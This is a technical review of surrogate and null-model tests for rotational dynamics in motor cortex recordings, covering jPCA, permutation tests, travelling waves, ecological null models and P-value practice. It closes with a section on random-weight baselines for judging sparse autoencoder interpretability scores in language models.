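For any such matrix, $\mathbf x^\top M\mathbf x = 0$, so the change is always at right angles to the state, which can circle the origin but not move towards or away from it. Within a single plane, this is the two-neuron oscillator used earlier to illustrate shuffles. At the speeds given above, the state makes 1.4 to 2.1 turns per second, or 28% to 43% of a turn in 200 ms.

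The least-squares solution makes clear what jPCA responds to. With $S = \sum_{t,c}\mathbf x\mathbf x^\top$, the best skew-symmetric matrix satisfies

$$MS + SM = \sum_{t,c}\big(\dot{\mathbf x}\,\mathbf x^\top - \mathbf x\,\dot{\mathbf x}^\top\big).$$

The right-hand side is zero unless some components consistently lead others in time. jPCA therefore measures leads and lags that persist across reaches.

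An unrestricted matrix for six components has 36 free entries and a skew-symmetric one has 15, so the restriction must cost some accuracy. If the cost is small, most of the linear dynamics are rotations. Churchland and Cunningham, in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, give the two fits for the plane of strongest rotation:

| Data | $R^2$, any linear system | $R^2$, rotations only |
|---|---|---|
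| Simulated neurons driven by two oscillations | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Motor cortex, 27 reaches | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Motor cortex, 108 reaches | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Arm and shoulder muscles | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Simulated neurons tuned to velocity | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Churchland and Cunningham asked whether jPCA might find rotations in any smooth data with several peaks. Their main reason for doubting this is that muscle activity is also smooth and has several peaks, but its trajectories, which often loop, do so in different directions for different reaches.

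The original study also included controls that shuffled neurons' responses between conditions, and jPCA found no rotations in the shuffled data. These controls show that jPCA does not create rotations from arbitrary high-dimensional data. But shuffling also removes most of the correlation between neurons, so the controls don't test whether correlated neurons with smooth firing rates would show rotations without being a dynamical system.

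### Tuned neurons with different delays

A small change to the velocity-tuned model is enough to make it rotate. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, pointed out that the simulations by Churchland and colleagues gave every neuron the same delay relative to the movement. In real recordings the delays vary, with a standard deviation of about 70 ms. Michaels and colleagues simulated 200 neurons during reaches in 13 directions, each with a preferred direction and its own delay. Apart from preparatory activity and noise, neuron $n$ responded to reach $c$ as

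$$x_n(t,c) = a_{nc}\,g(t-\tau_n),$$

where $g$ is a bump of activity, $\tau_n$ is the delay, and the amplitude $a_{nc}$ depends on the angle between the reach and the preferred direction. The rotations became much stronger once the delays varied by more than the width of the bump.

This model needs both different delays and tuning to direction to produce rotations. jPCA subtracts each neuron's average over reaches, which leaves $(a_{nc}-\bar a_n)\,g(t-\tau_n)$. In these remaining responses, one neuron consistently leads another only if the two have different delays and their amplitudes vary together across reaches. Tuning to direction makes the amplitudes vary together, since neurons with similar preferred directions respond strongly to the same reaches.

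To distinguish this model from a dynamical system, Michaels and colleagues developed a covariance-matched permutation test. For each neuron, they randomly reassigned whole response curves to different reaches. A program then repeatedly swapped two of a neuron's curves and kept the swap if it brought the covariance between neurons closer to the original. After many thousands of attempts, the match reached 95%. The surrogates are as smooth as the original data because they consist entirely of recorded curves. Unlike corrected Fisher randomization (CFR), the method does not mix curves from different neurons.

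As their statistic, Michaels and colleagues took the $R^2$ for rotations divided by the $R^2$ for any linear system, over all six components.

| Data | Ratio | $p$ in the permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to velocity, with varying delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Neurons also tuned to position, acceleration and jerk, with varying delays | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Neurons driven by two oscillations | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
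| Recurrent network trained to produce reaches | 0.74 | < 0.001 |
| Motor cortex of one monkey | 0.77 | < 0.001 |

Both tuning models had a higher ratio than the real neurons, so a high ratio alone is not evidence for a dynamical system. A plain shuffle would not have exposed this problem, because it destroyed the rotations in both the velocity-tuned neurons and the neurons driven by oscillations. Restoring the covariance brought the rotations back only in the tuned neurons. The recording's ratio was 4.1 standard deviations above the mean of its surrogates.

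The separation is not perfect. The model with richer tuning came fairly close to significance, so a more elaborate one might reach it. The test can also miss real dynamics. Michaels and colleagues note that oscillators with the same phase in every reach would not produce a significant result. When they repeated the test on random subsets of the monkey's neurons and reaches, they generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions to reach significance.

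### Linear dynamics and the similarity of reaches

The permutation test keeps the smoothness of the responses and the covariance between neurons, much like a surrogate-TN, but reassigning curves to reaches destroys another primary feature, the similarity between conditions that comes from shared tuning. Elsayed and Cunningham's test preserved this similarity too. They reduced recordings from 108 reach conditions to 28 components, fitted a linear dynamical system, and compared its $R^2$ with the values for surrogates. The recorded data had a higher $R^2$ than every surrogate type, including surrogate-TNC. However, $R^2$ measured the fit of linear dynamics of any kind, of which rotation is only one.

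Keeping the features across conditions raised the null distribution markedly. A likely reason is that similar conditions make a linear system easier to fit. Suppose the responses to all 108 reaches are weighted sums of $K$ basic trajectories,

$$\mathbf x(t,c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(c)\,\mathbf z_k(t).$$

A matrix that fits the $K$ basic trajectories then fits every reach. With 20 time steps and only one basic trajectory, the matrix has to fit 20 states in 28 dimensions, and an exact solution exists for almost any curve. Five trajectories give 100 states, and 108 unrelated reaches give 2,160. Surrogate-TN datasets draw each condition independently, so one matrix has to fit many unrelated trajectories and fits them badly. Surrogate-TNC datasets keep the recording's similarity between reaches, so they are easier to fit. A study whose null omitted tuning would therefore have greatly overstated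 how far the dynamics exceed what simple features produce.

Surrogate-TNC may even be too strict, because a dynamical system would itself make conditions similar in this way. Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, used the same regularity as evidence for dynamics. In a linear system without input, the state at any time is a fixed transformation of the starting state:

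$$\mathbf x(t,c) = A(t)\,\mathbf x(0,c).$$

If the starting states for all reaches can be built from a few basic profiles across conditions, the activity at every later time can be built from the same profiles, even as $A(t)$ maps it onto new combinations of neurons. The data are then simplest across conditions. If neurons instead follow external variables, the activity is $B\,\mathbf v(t,c)$, where $\mathbf v$ lists the variables and $B$ holds each neuron's tuning. Having only a few variables limits the number of patterns across neurons, but the profiles across conditions can keep changing, so the data are simplest across neurons.

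Motor cortex recordings were simplest across conditions, and among the existing models that Seely and colleagues examined, only the dynamical ones had this structure. This result complements the surrogate test because it uses a feature that surrogate-TNC holds fixed. It counts against the tuning models that researchers had proposed, but someone could still devise one with the right structure. The equation also assumes that no input arrives during the reach, but the data would be just as simple if an input depended on the condition through the same few profiles.

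### Firing in sequence

Some critics accept that the rotations exist but doubt that they reveal anything new. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* that a rotation is simply what a sequence of firing looks like after a linear projection. When neurons peak one after another, their projected activity traces a loop, much as a sine plotted against a cosine traces a circle.

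Lebedev and colleagues looked for such a sequence in 218 neurons that Churchland and colleagues had made available. They averaged each neuron's response over the 108 reaches and sorted the neurons by the time of their peak. This showed a clear wave of activity, and the same order persisted, with some jitter, in individual reaches. They then split the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the average activity of the three groups against one another. The plots showed a family of curved paths that hardly changed when they shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron.

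Lebedev and colleagues also simulated 218 neurons with no resemblance to motor cortex. Each neuron fired in a Gaussian bump, 1 ms after the previous neuron, with a random amplitude in each of 108 conditions. With its default settings, jPCA returned only noise. They attributed this to ill-conditioned data, meaning that the conditions were too similar for the method to work. jPCA returned circles when they delayed the whole sequence by 150 ms in half of the conditions, or when they kept the original timing but did not subtract each neuron's average. It returned no circles under any setting when all the neurons fired at once. They concluded that the method gives little insight into how neurons control movement, since an arbitrary simulation could reproduce the published pictures. They added that multiple regression on the same recordings could produce other shapes, such as Lissajous curves.

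The regression argument is the weaker part of this case. A regression on 218 neurons can use readouts that account for very little of the activity, whereas jPCA is limited to the six largest components, and its main plane held 28% of the variance on average.

The simulations are harder to dismiss, but their delay does more than fix a numerical problem. With random amplitudes, the remainders after subtraction are unrelated between neurons, so no neuron consistently leads another and jPCA's noisy output is correct. Delaying half of the conditions introduces variation across conditions that all the neurons share, because each neuron's remainder then depends on whether the sequence came early or late. On average, the remainders in one half are the negatives of those in the other. Reversing the sign of a path in a plane turns it by 180° about the origin, which leaves its direction of rotation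 unchanged. Real recordings could also contain some variation in timing, but Churchland and colleagues aligned their data precisely to the start of the movement, which leaves little room for shifts as large as 150 ms.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and the disputed evidence is in the activity that differs between reaches. Churchland and colleagues had warned that without subtracting the average response across conditions, the rotations are often alike in all conditions, which makes it hard to tell dynamics from more trivial causes. They therefore called it more conservative to interpret only the activity that differs. Lebedev and colleagues have shown that the part of the response common to all conditions rotates because of the order in which neurons fire.

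Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the argument to several published datasets. In their simplest model, neuron $j$ fires in a Gaussian bump that peaks at time $a + bj$. There is no rotation if $b$ is zero, because all the neurons fire together, or if $b$ is very large, because their activity no longer overlaps. At intermediate values, activity travels through the population as a wave, and its projection rotates. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon.

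Kuzmina and colleagues also found that a travelling wave is enough to make the trajectory of a single condition turn, but whether the trajectories of many conditions turned together depended mostly on how variation between conditions compared with variation within them. They caution against judging rotations by eye. They measured how sharply trajectories curve in the full space of 218 neurons and again after projection onto two principal components. Projection often distorted the curves and sometimes reversed the direction in which they turned.

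### What the surrogates say about sequences

The tensor maximum entropy (TME) test rules out means and covariances as the cause of the dynamics, but not sequences. Its surrogates do not keep each neuron's own average time course, so one neuron peaks before another only by chance. A recording with a consistent firing order could therefore exceed every TME surrogate, whatever produced that order. Subtracting each neuron's average over reaches removes only the part of the sequence that is the same in every reach.

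The permutation test by Michaels and colleagues gives a more direct answer, because it reassigns a neuron's curves to other reaches without changing the neuron's usual place in the firing sequence. The motor cortex data rotated significantly more than surrogates with the same firing order and covariance between neurons. Lebedev and colleagues object that permuted data may be ill-conditioned, so that jPCA misses rotations in the surrogates. This cannot fully explain the result, because the permuted data from the velocity-tuned model did rotate once the covariance was restored. However, the evidence from real neurons is limited to one monkey's dataset.

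Neurons in a system that rotates necessarily peak in some order, so the wave that Lebedev and colleagues found is what Churchland and colleagues would predict. A sequence therefore does not compete with a dynamical system as an explanation in the way that smoothness does. The wave could equally come from tuned neurons with different delays, from an input that arrives already in sequence, or from connections within motor cortex. Choosing among these explanations requires evidence of how the activity responds to changes in the task, the feedback or the activity itself.

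### Other movements, areas and species

Researchers soon applied the hypothesis to other recordings. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* reported similar rotations in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body. Each had a 96-channel electrode array in the hand area of motor cortex and used an index finger on a touchpad to move a cursor to one of eight targets. In 2019, Stavisky and colleagues described brief rotations in the same area while two people with paralysis spoke.

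Kuzmina and colleagues list both human studies among those whose results could be ambiguous because they included few movement conditions. Eight targets is also just below the minimum that Michaels and colleagues found, although that minimum came from one monkey and would differ for recordings with stronger or cleaner signals.

In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) found that primary motor cortex does not show rotational dynamics when monkeys grasp objects. According to the survey by Kuzmina and colleagues, activity in the supplementary motor area, which lies next to motor cortex, did not rotate during reaching but did when monkeys estimated time intervals. These negative results are evidence that jPCA does not find rotations in all neural data. They also limit the claim that rotations are a general mechanism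 for producing movement, since such a mechanism should apply to the hand as well as the arm.

The survey is less reassuring about how researchers interpret the results. Some explained the lack of rotations in the supplementary motor area by its need to keep track of context over time. Others explained rotations in a speech area of the temporal lobe by a similar need, with the rotations acting as a clock. If the same account can explain both the presence and the absence of rotations, observing either does little to test it.

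*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) compared population trajectories across animals without relying on rotations. When different monkeys, or different mice, performed the same task, their trajectories matched closely after alignment, and more closely than TME surrogates did. Shared means and covariances are therefore not enough to explain the similarity. However, similar movements also produce similar sensory feedback, which could contribute to it.

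### Rotations from feedback

Feedback can produce rotations that pass the TME test even without connections within motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a 50 ms delay. They had to return the arm to its position after a push in one task and reach for targets in another.

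For the network that resisted pushes, a purely rotational system fitted the output layer with an $R^2$ of 0.55. The median for TME surrogates was 0.27, so the primary features alone accounted for about half of the 0.55. The study then removed all recurrent connections (those between units of the same layer) and retrained the network. Without them, the network's activity could change only in response to changing input. The rotations remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.43 for pushes ($p = 0.02$) and 0.46 for reaches ($p = 0.01$). The fit of an unrestricted linear system, the statistic Elsayed and Cunningham used, was no longer significant in either task ($p = 0.3$ and $0.15$).

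The rotations came from the movement of the arm. During a movement that starts and stops, a joint's velocity peaks before its angle has finished changing, so plotting one against the other gives a partial loop. In monkeys that resisted pushes to the arm, rotations were significant in motor cortex ($R^2 = 0.41$) and just as strong in the somatosensory and parietal areas that process feedback from the limb (0.49). Joint angles and velocities also showed rotations, with values from 0.38 to 0.54, while $R^2$ for muscle activity was at most 0.09.

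TME tests were unreliable with fewer than 30 signals, and even neural rotations lost their significance in samples that small. The study therefore compared joints and muscles with equally small random subsets of neurons instead of surrogates. Muscles showed weaker rotations than the neurons in all but one of the monkeys, and joints showed stronger ones. This suggests that the small number of signals does not fully explain the absence of rotations in muscles, and that rotations are not unique to the brain.

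A statistically significant rotation was also not necessarily strong. When the simulated arm followed a target that moved at constant speed, the rotational fit dropped to 0.13 but was still significant. A TME null depends on the statistics of the dataset, so even a weak rotational fit can exceed it.

Feedback does not easily explain the rotation at the start of a reach. Churchland and colleagues noted that the rotation starts about 150 ms before the hand moves, when there is no feedback about the movement yet. Signals from other brain areas, including internal copies of the motor command, could still drive it. Local dynamics and feedback could also both contribute. In the simulated network that kept its recurrent connections, sensory input contributed about twice as much as those connections did to the activity of the input layer, although the study warns against applying this ratio to real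 brains.

### Changing the activity itself

A recording contains only the states that the activity visited, so no surrogate can show what would follow from other states. Experimenters can test this with a brain–computer interface, which moves a cursor according to the activity of recorded neurons and so lets them reward an animal for producing a chosen pattern. In earlier experiments, monkeys readily learned to control a cursor with combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but were less able to learn with combinations outside that range.

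Oby and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, applied this approach to the order of events in time. They identified the path that the population state in motor cortex naturally took as a monkey moved the cursor between targets, then challenged the animals to depart from it, including by passing through the same states in reverse. The animals could not, though they should have been able to if the usual order were only a habit or a reflection of the movement they had chosen. This is stronger evidence for a constraint on the activity than any $R^2$, because the monkeys had visual feedback and a reason to produce a different time course. The result doesn't locate the constraint, which could involve loops through other brain areas, and it doesn't depend on the natural path being a rotation.

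In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea and colleagues disturbed the activity directly by stimulating the motor cortex of monkeys with light or electrical pulses during reaches. If the population is a dynamical system, its activity after a pulse should depend on the state in which the pulse left it. A model neuron tuned to velocity should instead return to its usual rate as soon as the pulse ends, provided that the hand's movement has not changed. They could account for the effects of both kinds of stimulation with a model in which a self-contained, low-dimensional dynamical system shapes the activity during a reach. The model also offers a reason why reaching can withstand such disturbances. In the model, the surrounding circuit strongly amplifies other patterns of activity, but the dimensions used for the task are oriented so that this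 amplification hardly affects them.

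## What a test result does and does not show

A surrogate test cannot identify a mechanism by itself. Rejecting the null hypothesis rules out the preserved features as a sufficient explanation, but any mechanism that produces more of the structure than those features do would lead to the same rejection, so the result does not favor one such mechanism over another. For example, local dynamics, delayed feedback and inputs that arrive in sequence could all make motor cortex activity rotate more than its surrogates. Perturbation experiments can help to identify the mechanism.

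It is easy to conclude more than a test supports. The surrogate test in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* supports the conclusion that the responses have structure beyond correlations across time, neurons and stimuli, but it doesn't show that the recurrent connections in the study's model exist in the brain. The surrogates have no consistent leads and lags between neurons. If the real neurons do, a model in which neurons drive one another will tend to fit the real responses better than the surrogates, even when the delays come from the neurons' inputs.

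Even when a test rejects the null hypothesis, the primary features may still explain much of the effect. In the simulated feedback controller, they explained about half of the rotational fit.

Structure in the data is still there when a test does not reject the null model. For the stimulus readout in prefrontal cortex, the result casts doubt only on whether the readout adds anything to what was already known about tuning and correlations. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls such findings redundant because they explain the same aspect of the data twice, first as a known feature and again as a discovery.

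Failing to reject a null model can be informative, but only if the test could have detected a deviation large enough to matter. In the retina, the finding was that the pairwise model fit well. Rubinov points to particle physics, where researchers routinely publish searches that found nothing beyond the Standard Model, and those results limit what theorists can propose.

### Which facts count as simpler

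Calling a population finding a byproduct of tuning assumes that tuning comes first. Elsayed and Cunningham concede that tuning could instead be a consequence of population structure. Humphries describes an extreme version of this view, in which the coding seen in single neurons is an epiphenomenon of joint coding by the population. On this view, a neuron that fires before a mouse turns left contributes most to the trajectory that means "left", but is not itself tuned to left turns. Similarly, selectivity arises in the random networks in *Randomness with constraints*, though nobody built it into the cells.

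A small example shows why a surrogate test cannot settle the matter. Suppose neuron $n$ responds to reach direction $\theta$ as

$$x_n(\theta) = \cos(\theta - \varphi_n) = \cos\varphi_n\cos\theta + \sin\varphi_n\sin\theta,$$

where $\varphi_n$ is its preferred direction. If the preferred directions are evenly spread, the population state traces a circle as $\theta$ goes through all directions. Surrogates that kept every tuning curve would reproduce the circle exactly. But a program could also start from the circle, with coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and give each neuron random weights on the two coordinates. Every neuron would then have a cosine tuning curve. Each description implies the other, and the data are the same.

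The test therefore measures redundancy, which does not show which feature causes the other. Rubinov contrasts these tests with randomised medical trials, which can show causation because the treatment precedes the outcome. A comparison with surrogates can show causation only with further information about which feature came first. An experiment might supply that information. If silencing part of the population changed the tuning of the remaining neurons, tuning would look more like a product of the network than a property each cell gets from its own inputs.

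There is still a practical reason to treat tuning as given. Researchers had measured it in single neurons for decades before they recorded large populations, and a new claim should add to what they already knew. But this history does not show that tuning is causally prior to population structure.

### A null that contains the effect

Ecologists argued for years about this problem. In 1975 Jared Diamond described pairs of similar bird species near New Guinea that never shared an island, although each lived on several. He attributed this checkerboard pattern to competition. In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that chance alone would keep some pairs apart. They randomly rearranged tables showing which species lived on which islands. Their random tables preserved the number of islands each species occupied, the number of species on each island, and the range of species counts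 on the islands where each species occurred. For several groups of birds and bats, the real tables looked much like the random ones.

Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected that competition may already have shaped the totals that the random tables preserved. Suppose two species each occupy 5 of 10 islands and never share an island. If the null keeps only the number of islands per species, the chance of no overlap is $1/\binom{10}{5} = 1/252$, or 0.004. If it also keeps the number of species per island, which is one everywhere, then every permitted arrangement has no overlap and $P$ is 1. Whether the second null is fair depends on why each island holds only one species. The island might be too small for two, or one species might have driven the other out.

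Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, used the name "Narcissus effect" for the problem of a null model that already contains the effect under test. In a passage that McClain (2007) quotes, they write that the comparison is with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", not with randomness as such. McClain notes that ecologists who agree on the basic way to place species' ranges at random can still be uncertain about how to generate the null pattern.

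The two-species table is an extreme case because its totals leave no freedom. In a larger table, the totals usually leave some, and competition can still show up in what they don't fix. A null that contains part of the effect therefore makes a test conservative, so a rejection is more convincing, but a failure to reject is hard to interpret. In motor cortex, surrogate-TNC may contain part of the effect, but the recording still exceeded that null, so the result stands.

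### A null that almost anything beats

The opposite mistake is to use a null model that leaves out a known feature that would produce the effect. Rubinov calls such a model a strawman and contrasts it with a benchmark model, which includes all the important existing knowledge about a phenomenon. Testing a redundant feature against a strawman is circular, because the feature will almost always be significant.

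Rubinov's worked example is a toy network of cortical regions. The proposed discovery is a "controllable core", a group of regions that take relatively little stimulation to activate. Its strength in the toy network is 3.02, in arbitrary units.

| Null model | Features kept | Median and 95% interval | Effect over the null | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Number of connections of each region | 2.72 (2.62 to 2.88) | 0.30 (0.14 to 0.40) | < 0.01 |
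| Benchmark | Number of connections and the network's modules | 3.00 (2.87 to 3.12) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | 0.36 |

Anatomists already knew about modules, which are clusters of densely connected regions. Adding modules to the null removes almost all of the effect. The negative result is useful because the interval in the last row excludes an effect as large as the 0.30 estimated with the strawman null.

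Real findings have the same weakness. Many studies report that brain networks are "small worlds", with many closed triangles of connections and many shortcuts between distant parts. Their null models usually preserve each region's number of connections but not the modules, and a modular network is a small world anyway. Rubinov examined brain network studies from five recent years in ten journals and found at least one circular analysis of this kind in 56% of them. By extrapolation, the problem may have affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. The estimate is rough, depends on one researcher's view of what the field already knew, and does not measure how often the circular analysis was important to a study's conclusions.

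Even the tensor test is too weak by this standard. Rubinov lists it among the strongest null models in systems neuroscience but still classes it as a strawman, because it leaves out the role of neural activity in guiding movement. An animal's visual responses might be a byproduct of how it uses vision to act, and surrogates with matched covariances cannot be used to test this. The criticism is fair as a limit on what a rejection means but less helpful as advice, because Rubinov also acknowledges that nobody has a benchmark model of vision from which to draw surrogates. Requiring a null model to include all existing knowledge also risks the Narcissus effect, since some of that knowledge may describe consequences of the mechanism being tested.

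### P values from a limited number of surrogates

The usual $P$ value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of surrogates and $b$ is the number whose statistic is at least as large as the recording's. The added 1s count the recording itself because, if the null hypothesis is true, it is one more draw from the same distribution. With 100 surrogates, the smallest $P$ value is 1/101, or 0.0099. A value below 0.001 requires at least 1,000 surrogates.

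Many researchers use $b/m$ instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) reports that published values in genomics are often too small by about $1/m$ for this reason. The difference is usually tiny, but it becomes serious when a study runs thousands of tests, because a $P$ of zero remains significant after any correction for their number. According to Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), researchers who count the real value must run more permutations to report a small $P$, while those who leave it out can easily get a zero after a handful of permutations.

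Brainder also relays an objection from the statisticians Fortunato Pesarin and Luigi Salmaso that, if the null hypothesis is false, the real statistic comes from a different distribution and does not belong in the count. This is true, but a $P$ value is by definition calculated as if the null were true. The objection is better taken as a reminder that $(b+1)/(m+1)$ is a cautious figure rather than the best estimate of a very small tail probability.

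For motor cortex, Elsayed and Cunningham report $P < 0.001$ from 100 surrogates. The formula above cannot give a value that small with so few surrogates. The value could have come from dividing $b = 0$ by 100, or from fitting a smooth curve to the surrogate values and taking the area of its tail. If the null were true, an analyst who used the first method and reported "$P < 0.001$" whenever $b$ was zero would do so in one dataset out of 101, about ten times as often as the figure implies. The second method relies on the curve's shape beyond the range of the surrogate values. The count by itself supports $P < 0.01$, which is still good evidence against the null.

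Even the corrected formula is only approximate for these methods. The analyst fits the maximum entropy distribution to the recording, so the recording matches the target covariances exactly, while each surrogate matches them only approximately. The recording is therefore not quite equivalent to another draw from that distribution. *Testing maximum entropy models with e values* (Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald, 2026) describes tests designed for maximum entropy models as far less developed than those for standard statistical families, especially where every sample must satisfy the constraints exactly.

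A small $P$ is also easy to misread. Rubinov writes that, with suitable definitions, it can reflect the probability that a proposed discovery does not go beyond existing knowledge, but that probability also depends on how plausible the discovery was beforehand. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed findings exceed the primary features, and a test at the 5% level detects 80% of those. On average, the test will pass 8 of the 10 real findings and 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the significant results will be false.

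### Sample size, multiple tests and effect size

$P$ depends on the number of neurons recorded as well as the size of the effect. Suppose the statistic exceeds the surrogates' average by 0.02, and the null distribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 with 30 neurons. If the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, it will be 0.005 with 3,000. The same excess of 0.02 is then 4 standard deviations instead of 0.4. The distribution narrows more slowly if the neurons are correlated, but it still narrows. This is why rotations could lose their significance in small subsets of neurons, and why a test on a very large recording may reject almost any null.

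The difference between the recording's statistic and the surrogates' median, in the units of the statistic, is therefore more useful than $P$ alone. A difference expressed in standard deviations depends on sample size in the same way as $P$. The difference should come with an interval, as in the table above.

Choosing a statistic after looking at the data can also produce false positives. An analyst who sees a loop in the data and then tests for loops has already selected the most striking pattern. With ten independent statistics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant under the null is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the analyst can list the candidate statistics, they can correct for this by computing all of them on the recording and on every surrogate, then comparing the recording's largest standardised value with the largest from each surrogate.

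After choosing a statistic on one animal's data, it is safer to test it on another animal than on held-out trials from the same one. Held-out trials have fresh noise, but they come from the same neurons under the same conditions, so a loop that arose by chance from those neurons' tuning will appear in them too. The primary features will also replicate, so replication cannot show that a finding goes beyond those features.

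Testing many brain areas or task variables requires a correction, which increases the number of surrogates needed. The Bonferroni method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests $k$. At an overall level of 5%, a result can pass only if the number of surrogates per test, $m$, satisfies $m + 1 \ge 20k$. The 242 regions in the study of mouse expectations would need at least 4,839 surrogates each. Comparing one recording with surrogate-T, -TN and -TNC needs no correction if the analyst decides in advance that the claim depends on exceeding all three.

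### Choosing the features to preserve

The following procedure guards against both kinds of bad null.

1. State the proposed mechanism and its most serious rival before choosing surrogates. The null should contain what the rival would produce.
2. List the features that earlier work has established, along with those that the experiment or analysis imposes, such as smoothing, drift and the number of conditions.
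3. For each feature, consider whether the proposed mechanism would itself produce it. If not, preserve it. If so, run the test both with and without it. A result that depends on the choice shows which assumption the claim rests on.
4. Check that the statistic can still vary once those features are fixed.
5. Try the whole test on artificial data. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recommend this for ecology, using tables with known amounts of pattern and randomness. For neurons, simulate populations with only the preserved features, to count false positives, and others with a planted effect of a plausible size, to see how often the test finds it. Both should match the recording's number of neurons and conditions.
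6. Set the number of surrogates according to the smallest $P$ the study needs after correction, and report the effect over each null with its interval.

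## Networks with random weights as a baseline for interpretability

When an SAE trained on a language model has a latent that is active on city names, the network may have learned to represent cities. The main alternative explanation is that the pattern was already in the text and any network with the same architecture would have passed it on. To test this, researchers keep the architecture and inputs, replace the trained weights with random ones, and repeat the whole analysis, including training a new SAE.

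The use of randomized networks as a control began with work on image classifiers and probes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision, and found that randomizing the classifier's weights hardly changed the output of two popular ones. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Early studies found that probes also did surprisingly well on randomized networks, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

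### How the auto-interpretability score works

An SAE has far too many latents for people to read one by one, so researchers usually hand the job to a language model.

1. The model reads passages on which the latent is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "legal terms".
2. The model then sees the description together with new examples, and guesses which of them match the latent's activity.
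3. The score measures how often the guesses are right.

Step 2 has several versions. In "detection", the model predicts which passages contain a token (a word or part of a word) that activates the latent. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent is active on them. In an older version that takes more compute, the model predicts the activation at every token, and these predictions are correlated with the real values.

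A common summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The score remains in use. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described 100 neurons and sorted 20 new examples for each, half of which activated the neuron. Neurons in an ordinary dense network scored 0.605 on average, and those in a sparse network with the same prediction loss scored 43% higher. A dense network as wide as the sparse one scored only 0.667, so sparsity seems to matter more than width. But all these networks had been trained, and any latent or neuron whose activity is easy to predict scores well, whether or not training contributed to that.

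### Trained and random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-weights control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the network's input.

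| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Pythia's own values before training | Pythia's own values before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | As above | Trained |
| Control | Trained | A fresh Gaussian vector each time a token occurs |

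The SAEs decomposed the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Instead of using the activity penalty described earlier, they kept the 32 most active latents for each input and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 262,144 for the largest model. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 of its latents, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the descriptions.

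In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection and standard measures of reconstruction, such as explained variance, showed a similar pattern. The re-randomized networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and re-randomizing preserves this change, which the step-0 network lacks.

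The similarity persisted with ten times as much training data on two of the models, and with dictionaries of different sizes. A deliberately poor SAE trained on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and 4 active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were much like those of the better SAEs. A good score is therefore weak evidence about both the SAE and the network.

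With 100 latents per SAE, the comparison could miss a small difference. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.04 would be hard to detect. But the argument holds even if the scores differ, as long as the score for the network with random weights covers most of the distance from chance to the trained network's score.

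### Why random networks score well

The control scores near chance despite its trained weights, whereas the fully re-randomized network scores well without any. The main difference affecting their scores is that a token has the same embedding every time it occurs in the re-randomized network but not in the control. Consistent inputs therefore matter more to this score than training does.

The network's text input is extremely sparse because each position holds only one of about 50,000 possible tokens. Even random embeddings give each token its own direction, and random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The residual stream carries these directions forward, so an SAE can easily learn a latent that responds to a single token. A description such as "the word 'papers'" then predicts the latent's activity almost perfectly.

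Heap and colleagues' examples fit this account. In the untrained network, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers", whether the word meant people or shoes. In the fully re-randomized network, a latent was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. By contrast, a latent from a middle layer of the trained network was active on "Development" in passages about economic development, and once on "Authority" in the same context.

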